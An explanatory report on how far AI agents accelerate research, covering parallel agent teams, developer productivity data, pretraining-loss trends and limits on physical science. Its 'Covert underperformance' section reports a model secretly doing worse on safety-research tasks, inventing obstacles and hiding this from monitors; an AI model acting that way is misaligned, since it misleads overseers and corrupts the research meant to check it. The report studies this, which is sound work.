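A company whose agents often fail at long projects can assign more agents to each project. How much this helps depends on how the company combines their work. It can have every agent attempt the whole problem and keep the best result, which requires a reliable way to score the results. It can have the agents vote on an answer, which works only if they make different mistakes. Or it can split the problem into parts and combine the finished parts, which suits some problems much better than others.

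### Keeping the best attempt

Suppose each agent makes one independent attempt at a task, and the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. On average, the best of four attempts is 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical attempt, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations better, so using 250 times as many agents only about triples the gain. If the attempts instead have a correlation of c with each other, both gains are multiplied by √(1 − c), because extra attempts can't improve what they all share.

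In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three of four optimisation tasks. Their best score on a programming-contest problem was 21% higher, but they gained nothing on training a small language model. Their progress also slowed, with the contest score improving by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget. Agents that could communicate did 13% better on another task but slightly worse on the contest problem, and their progress still slowed. On the one task where the parallel agents kept improving, a team that also periodically cleared its session histories finished 15% ahead of them. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from agents getting stuck in their earlier work rather than running out of ideas.

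### Voting among similar copies

Each agent's error can be divided into a part that all the copies share and a part of its own. If the errors of any two copies have correlation c, the shared part makes up a fraction c of the error variance (the average squared error, if the errors average zero), and the agent's own part makes up 1 − c. Averaging the answers of N copies shrinks the agents' own parts but leaves the shared part as it was. The fraction of the original variance that remains is

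c + (1 − c)/N

| Number of copies | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 67% | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 50.5% | 90.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If the errors of any two copies have correlation c, averaging N copies is as useful as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent agents, which can't exceed 1/c. At c = 0.5, averaging removes at most half of the variance, so a million copies are about as useful as two independent agents. The formula is for averages of numbers, but correlated errors also limit the benefit of voting on an answer.

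*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimates how many independent agents a team is equivalent to. Up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered questions, read each other's answers and revised their own twice. Judged by the variety of their final answers, 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic word problems.

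Debate caused some of this conformity. On the word problems, agents that reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's kept as much variety as about six independent agents. But the extra variety made little difference to accuracy, which rose from 10% to 26–28% with or without debate. The improvement seems to have come almost entirely from giving the agents a second try.

In this study, copies of the same model agreed more often than their accuracy can explain. Agreement alone doesn't prove that copies share errors, since accurate agents also agree when they are right. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering, got 87% of one set of questions right alone. Copies with that accuracy and independent errors would have agreed about 77% of the time, but after debate, its copies gave the same answer about 98% of the time.

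Mixing models from three developers raised a team's maximum value from 1.2 to 1.9 independent agents on one set of questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. Most of the models were small, and today's best models may behave differently. But a larger Qwen model had even less variety than the small one, and Kelly and colleagues found that frontier models also tend to repeat their errors on the same questions. A company with millions of copies of one excellent model could add variety by including other developers' models, but some of those might be worse.

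### Dividing the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 experiments. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. Each team had roughly the same total number of steps as a single agent. The table compares the teams' average success with a single agent's.

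| Benchmark | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could search different sources at the same time, but in the Minecraft tasks each step depended on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting them. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and spent much of its budget on messages. Adding agents also tended to reduce success on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time.

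Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures created, while failed tasks became only 1.1 to 1.3 times as common. The study used 2025 models and only 20 tasks for each of the two programming benchmarks, and its statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results. The study provides stronger evidence that the type of task matters than that any particular threshold will hold for newer agents.

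Giving a team the same number of steps as one agent is also a strict test. A company that can run millions of copies may care more about what a team can finish by a deadline. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) gave one agent and a team of five the same 20 minutes to discover a force law with six layers. The team did better in all eight comparisons. It scored three and the single agent one, but the score counts only the layers solved before the first failure. In total, the team solved four layers and the single agent three. The team could make more model calls in 20 minutes, so its advantage was in speed and not necessarily in efficiency.

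### AReaL-RSI: shared findings and specialised roles

Agents can also share what they learn while each works on the whole problem. In AReaL-RSI (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), a system from Ant Group and two universities, a leader agent follows the progress of several researcher agents and advises them. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026, *AREAL-RSI*) designed the system to keep one agent's mistake from misleading the others. The leader can send an unexplained problem to only one additional researcher, but can share a finding more widely once there is evidence for it. Each finding comes with the conditions under which an agent tested it. After a project, the leader revises the instructions, notes and procedures that later teams will use, but the underlying model's weights don't change.

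Zhou and colleagues compared AReaL-RSI with Codex-Goal, in which OpenAI's coding agent works toward a lasting goal. They tested both with GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to improve the software that helps a model do command-line tasks, write faster GPU kernels (low-level programs that run on AI chips), and complete four AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model and making a model resist jailbreaks. AReaL-RSI did better on all six measures with both models. With Astra, it raised success on the command-line tasks from 85.4% to 87.6%, and its kernels ran 8.59 times as fast as the reference versions on average, versus 6.28 times for Codex-Goal. But on kernels and AI research, each of AReaL-RSI's researcher agents had as much time as Codex-Goal had in total, so the team had more total time.

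A second comparison gives better evidence about teamwork because every arrangement had four agents. The agents worked independently, shared their experience, or shared their experience and had specialised research roles. The table gives the running time (latency) of each team's best kernel in milliseconds.

| Model and kernel task | Independent | Shared experience | Shared experience and roles |
|---|---|---|---|
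| Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| Luna, L3P10 | failed | failed | failed |
| Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

Sharing experience helped in five of the seven cases where the teams produced a working kernel, but it made Luna's kernels 31% and 13% slower in the other two. Teams that both shared experience and had roles did best in all seven. Their kernels took 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of independent agents and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that only shared experience.

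Zhou and colleagues ran each arrangement once per task, so chance may explain some of the individual gains. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because if the three arrangements were equally good, a particular one would win all seven comparisons only about once in 2,200 tries. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from the roles or from how the leader assigned them, and it has no results for larger teams.

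The choice of model mattered more than how the team was organised. When the agents worked independently, replacing Luna with Astra cut running time by 35 to 73% on the three tasks that both completed. Luna's best-organised team never matched four uncoordinated copies of Astra. On one task, no Luna team produced a correct kernel.

### Large software projects

Some companies have used much larger teams to write software. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, first gave twenty agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held on to their claims for too long, so the team worked only as fast as two or three agents. A simpler system for claiming tasks was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor had more success when some agents planned the work and others carried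 it out. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in about a week.

But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a summary of a later Cursor experiment, compares an old and a new way of coordinating the same model on the same task. The final database engine had 64,305 lines under the old method and 9,908 under the new one, with the same working result. Conflicts between agents' edits fell from over 70,000 to under 1,000, mostly because the number of commits (saved sets of changes) fell from 68,000 to 1,000.

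Cursor found that agents whose edits conflicted tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. It then had a neutral agent merge conflicting edits and had planners record their decisions in shared design documents. Shared notes alone may not be enough to coordinate agents. In one run described in *Stateless Language Agents*, two agents built the same feature even though one had announced its plan, because the other would have seen the announcement only if it had re-read the right note.

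Better tests can make a project easier to divide. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. At first, each agent could work on a different failed test. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler, GCC, to compile most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for bugs in different remaining files.

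This is a small example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, and a person had to invent it. It also depended on a working compiler that already existed. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, points out that the best-known agent-built projects have a simple, checkable test of success, which most real software lacks. Much AI research also lacks such a test.

### When agents run out of improvements

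Even a well-coordinated team may run out of improvements it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only a share h on the lower branches. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, who find apples at rates r_H and r_A, the share of apples left is

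h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1). The table shows what share of all the apples agents and people would each pick alone.

| Units of spending | People only | Agents only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 26% | 29% |
| 6 | 45% | 30% |
| 12 | 70% | 30% |

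Agents do better than people on budgets below about 3.4 units and worse on larger ones. Raising the agents' budget from three units to six gains almost nothing, whether the money is spent on longer runs or more copies. The best plan in this example is to spend the first 1.35 units on agents and the rest on people.

In this model, a more capable AI system raises h and causes a single jump in progress. Frequent releases could make the jumps look like steady growth. Agents could keep improving AI without people only if each doubling of their time horizon let them find enough new improvements to more than double the next generation's time horizon. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out the help that agents give to people and the possibility that a human discovery lets agents find new improvements.

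METR (2026) turned the idea into a measurement called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past entries suggested that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500.

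METR then had six AI models try to improve a version that trained in about 86 seconds. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to about $10,000, including chips for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR checked them. The two best models made training only about 1.5% and 1% faster, gains that would take people two or three days to achieve. The contest's maintainer thought many of their changes could be merged but were mostly "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

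The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, though the measured speed-ups don't. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because it couldn't easily count time spent discussing ideas or the research behind them. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR expects that a more efficient setup would save money without raising the maximum speed-up much. The starting version already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer for the agents to find.

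Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If so, cheaper copies and larger teams would advance research less than more capable models would. Results from a related contest suggest that capability has risen quickly. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting about eight days, to improve the optimiser that adjusts NanoGPT's parameters during training. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the target score and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5's best score fell from 3,010 after one day to 2,726 after almost nine (lower is better), so it was still finding improvements long after the first day. The contest differs from METR's, but METR's figures are probably already too low for the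 best models.

### The missing experiment on team size

None of these experiments measures how much faster research goes when a team becomes hundreds of times larger. AReaL-RSI compared different arrangements of four agents, and METR's runs used one agent at a time. Cursor used hundreds but didn't report how the same project would have gone with ten. Going from four agents to the 20 million researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate takes about 22 doublings, so a small error in the estimated return to each doubling would compound into a very large error overall.

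Trammell's proposed fixed-time test could fill much of this gap if researchers ran it several times each with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. By itself, the test would not show how much of any diminishing returns came from larger teams duplicating more work and how much came from their using up the easy improvements sooner. Researchers could separate these effects by also running 100 agents one after another, each starting from the best solution so far. Those agents would face the same rising difficulty as 100 agents working at once, but they could see all the earlier work. If the simultaneous team made less progress, the difference would measure how much was lost by working in parallel. At METR's price of about $10,000 per agent, one trial with 1,000 agents would cost about $10 million, which the leading AI companies could afford much more easily than outside researchers.

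## Records and productivity studies from AI developers

AI companies run agents on real research every day, so their records could provide evidence that small experiments can't. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent running time. Using them to estimate how much faster AI itself is improving takes several more steps, and nearly every step lowers the estimate.

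### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved and added to its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

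The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of supervision, because it includes code from engineers who direct Claude at every step. Anthropic also tracks the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The rest has probably sped up too, since people also use AI for work they supervise closely.

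OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents run. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median was near zero in February and jumped in late July. He guesses that staff got access at that point to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

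Three agents per person is still a tiny workforce compared with the 20 million researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips could supply. One reason may be that agents still need people to direct them. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had more computing power by then, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

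Anthropic's tests show a similar divide between carrying out research and choosing what to research. In one test, Claude has to make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

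To test research judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked Claude models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This selection favours the AI, because the researcher had chosen badly each time. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore already be useful as a second opinion, but a company that let it make every decision would lose many of the good decisions its researchers would have made.

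### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the true gain. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they still needed the same mix of code and other work, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding would only double their output of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that each idea or experiment now comes with much more code. The value of the extra code depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and the rest of a researcher's work. At σ = 1, a researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

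The answer hardly depends on σ. It is 2.75 at σ = 0.5 and 2.91 at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers will have moved time out of coding. To produce eight times as much code, they must have become about 23 times faster per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. At σ = 2, code is a good substitute, so they will have moved time into coding, and becoming less than five times faster per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel when output rises about eightfold.

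The same reasoning gives rare evidence about σ inside AI research. If σ were 0.3, Anthropic's staff would have to code 114 times faster than before while spending only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, near the bottom of the range used in growth models, which is taken from the wider economy. But this assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. If they write extra code because it has become easy or fun, the true σ could be lower.

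Much of the extra code may also be worth less than the old code. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. Some of the code also does jobs nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it was presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. For much the same reason, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

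Kwa's central estimate, which allows for some of this, is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. AI progress speeds up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. The table shows each step of the calculation, starting with the code.

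| | All code counted equally | AI code 1.83 times as wordy |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Pace of AI progress with the same compute | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The last step, from researchers' productivity to the pace of progress, is the least certain. On Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that it would take a fivefold speed-up and puts the figure in AI Futures Project's model at about eight. Anthropic has said it would take roughly ten times the gain it observes. Redwood interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up, which it considers far too high. If Anthropic were right, the 2.8-fold speed-up in the table would make progress only about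 20% faster. This disagreement is again about compute bottlenecks, and Anthropic, which has the best data, is more pessimistic than Redwood.

Anthropic also reports that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that they have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. In February 2026, before Mythos Preview's release, Amodei told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier.

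### What developers report and what trials find

The best-designed study of AI's effect on programmers is also one of the oldest. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Outside experts had also predicted a speed-up. AI Engineer reports that Becker, one of the researchers, watched many of the screen recordings and mostly saw reasonable prompting, which counts against the suspicion that the developers used the tools badly.

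Those tools are long out of date, and the developers knew their own code unusually well, so the slowdown doesn't show how AI affects programmers' speed now. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect developers perceived and the measured effect is harder to dismiss. METR knows of no other study that has compared developers' own estimates with experimental results for the same people.

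METR repeated the trial later in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers its February 2026 update, concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, which made the measured gain too small. If AI tripled a developer's speed on half of all tasks and did nothing for the rest, and the developer withheld the tasks it sped up, METR would find no effect. Developers had also begun running several agents at once, so the time a task took from start to finish no longer reflected the work that went into it.

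Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed and value, since someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in a tenth of the time but have little need for it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gains on three differently worded questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents put their gain a year earlier at 1.3 times and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

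These people were not a random sample. Only about 2% of those METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

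The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude the unneeded dashboards, but Anthropic suspects that many people didn't think carefully about it and that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, the way Anthropic framed it and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Replacing the fourfold figure with Kwa's 2.5 would lower Cunningham and colleagues' 9% gain per index point to about 6%, further below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

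### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's overall rate of progress reflects every bottleneck, including any that nobody has identified. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

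Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The result also depends heavily on the choice of starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier calculation by Anthropic in which growth was 1.86 times faster if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it began with Opus 4.6, the next model.

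If progress has doubled in speed and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI on its own would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's method gives the same figure from lines of code if all the code counts equally. It is mildly reassuring that the two calculations use different data, but both have such wide margins of error that the close match is partly luck.

The acceleration may also have a simpler explanation, a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models made a similar single jump about a year later,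 perhaps because Anthropic was later to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning. If so, the pace should now stay roughly steady, but if AI is speeding up research, the pace should keep increasing as the models improve. Another year of data would help distinguish the two explanations.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up was already larger, and METR calculated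 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives a longer record of progress at a single company, using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its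 own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In other words, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave the right token used to rise by 2% a year and is now rising by 17%. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should instead produce a slowing decline in loss, because each tenfold increase in compute should lower the loss by less than the one before.

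AI could have started the acceleration by helping researchers find better training methods, but the timing makes this unlikely. The acceleration began in February 2026, when OpenAI's median researcher was still using almost no AI agents, and the agents' running time didn't overtake human working time until June. AI may well have contributed more to the models from later in the year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI may bring a burst of better training methods as early as 2027.

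In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary cause, which is that OpenAI was catching up after reportedly failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could use all of that research and the computing power it had built up in the meantime. The loss would then fall quickly until OpenAI caught up, and after that at roughly its old rate. This explanation fits the dates better than AI labour does, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is right.

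OpenAI could narrow down the causes by publishing each model's training compute. If the new models' loss is about what older methods would have achieved with the same compute, scale explains the change. If it is much lower, OpenAI has found better methods, though it would still be unclear whether people or AI found them. Some of the improvement could also be specific to the test, for example if newer models trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's.

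Even a real sevenfold acceleration in loss wouldn't mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Two capability indexes have also stayed on trend even though OpenAI's loss has not. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

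### Covert underperformance

Forecasts of automated research usually assume that AI systems will do their best on every task researchers give them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes doesn't. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research to make AI more capable, but about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect this.

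The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. In GPT-6 Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

False results do more damage than lower output, because a researcher who reads that a good idea failed may drop it for good. A company could easily make up for lower output. For example, it could offset a fall from 16% to 10% by running 60% more copies. Asking other copies to repeat the work might not correct false results, since they would probably have the same doubts. The problem also wouldn't show up in a count like OpenAI's agent-workdays, where an hour spent inventing obstacles counts the same as an hour of research.

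GPT-6 Astra did better on capabilities research, so the experiment doesn't suggest that AI is holding back on that kind of work. The result may therefore have little direct effect on forecasts of faster AI progress. But it doesn't show whether later models will have doubts about other kinds of work, and a company that relied on them for most of its research might not notice if they did.

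## Evidence from laboratories and clinics: how fast physical research can go

AI companies run most of their experiments on chips. Other sciences also need cells, animals, patients and instruments, which researchers can't copy the way they copy software. Forecasts that AI will compress decades of science into a few years depend on how much of this physical work AI can speed up or avoid.

### Returns to intelligence

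In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a smarter worker would finish a task. He lists five things that could hold up even very intelligent researchers: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

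Amodei still expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from broad discoveries made perhaps once a year, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

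CRISPR is good evidence that useful ideas can lie unnoticed in existing knowledge. But it was chosen with hindsight, and a list of successes doesn't show how many equally promising ideas failed in the laboratory. Amodei himself is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments some minimum number of times and each one takes time.

### Three centuries in a decade

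William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought reach an even higher figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They apply the idea-production equation to the whole economy, with λ = ¾ and β = 2.4, so technology grows 0.31 (λ/β) times as fast as research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so technology normally grows by 1.25% a year. They measure technological progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital.

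Their conservative scenario starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers together. From then on, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, because the supply of chips doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. After ten years, research effort is about 10 million times as large, and they calculate that technology is about 50 times as advanced, which would take more than 300 years of normal progress. Solving the equation with smooth growth instead gives about 33 times, or 280 years of normal progress. The scenario doesn't need an intelligence explosion, since research effort grows without any feedback from better technology.

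The result depends heavily on how useful extra researchers are. With λ at ¾, each tenfold increase in research effort makes progress 5.6 times faster, however many researchers there already are. In a footnote that credits Trammell, Forethought allows for experiments that have to happen one after another. Each tenfold increase then adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, which reaches about 20% a year at the end of the decade and averages about 11%. With normal growth at 1.5%, that is roughly 70 years of progress in ten, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Forethought accepts that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this assumption.

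The main calculation, which produces the 300-year figure, treats research as pure thought. Forethought expects physical experiments to slow progress, but argues that the average across fields is what matters. A century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields even if medicine did not advance. That would not support Amodei's forecast, which is about medicine.

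### Jones's model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, presents a model that can be used to compare fields. (He is not the Charles Jones behind the idea-production equation.) In the model, the effect of AI depends on three things: the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The parameter θ measures the last of these and plays the same role as ρ in the earlier two-input formula. A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

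Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up a share a of today's research spending, and each dollar spent on those tasks now achieves κ times as much. If θ is −1 and the research budget stays the same, Jones's model implies that progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/√κ)²

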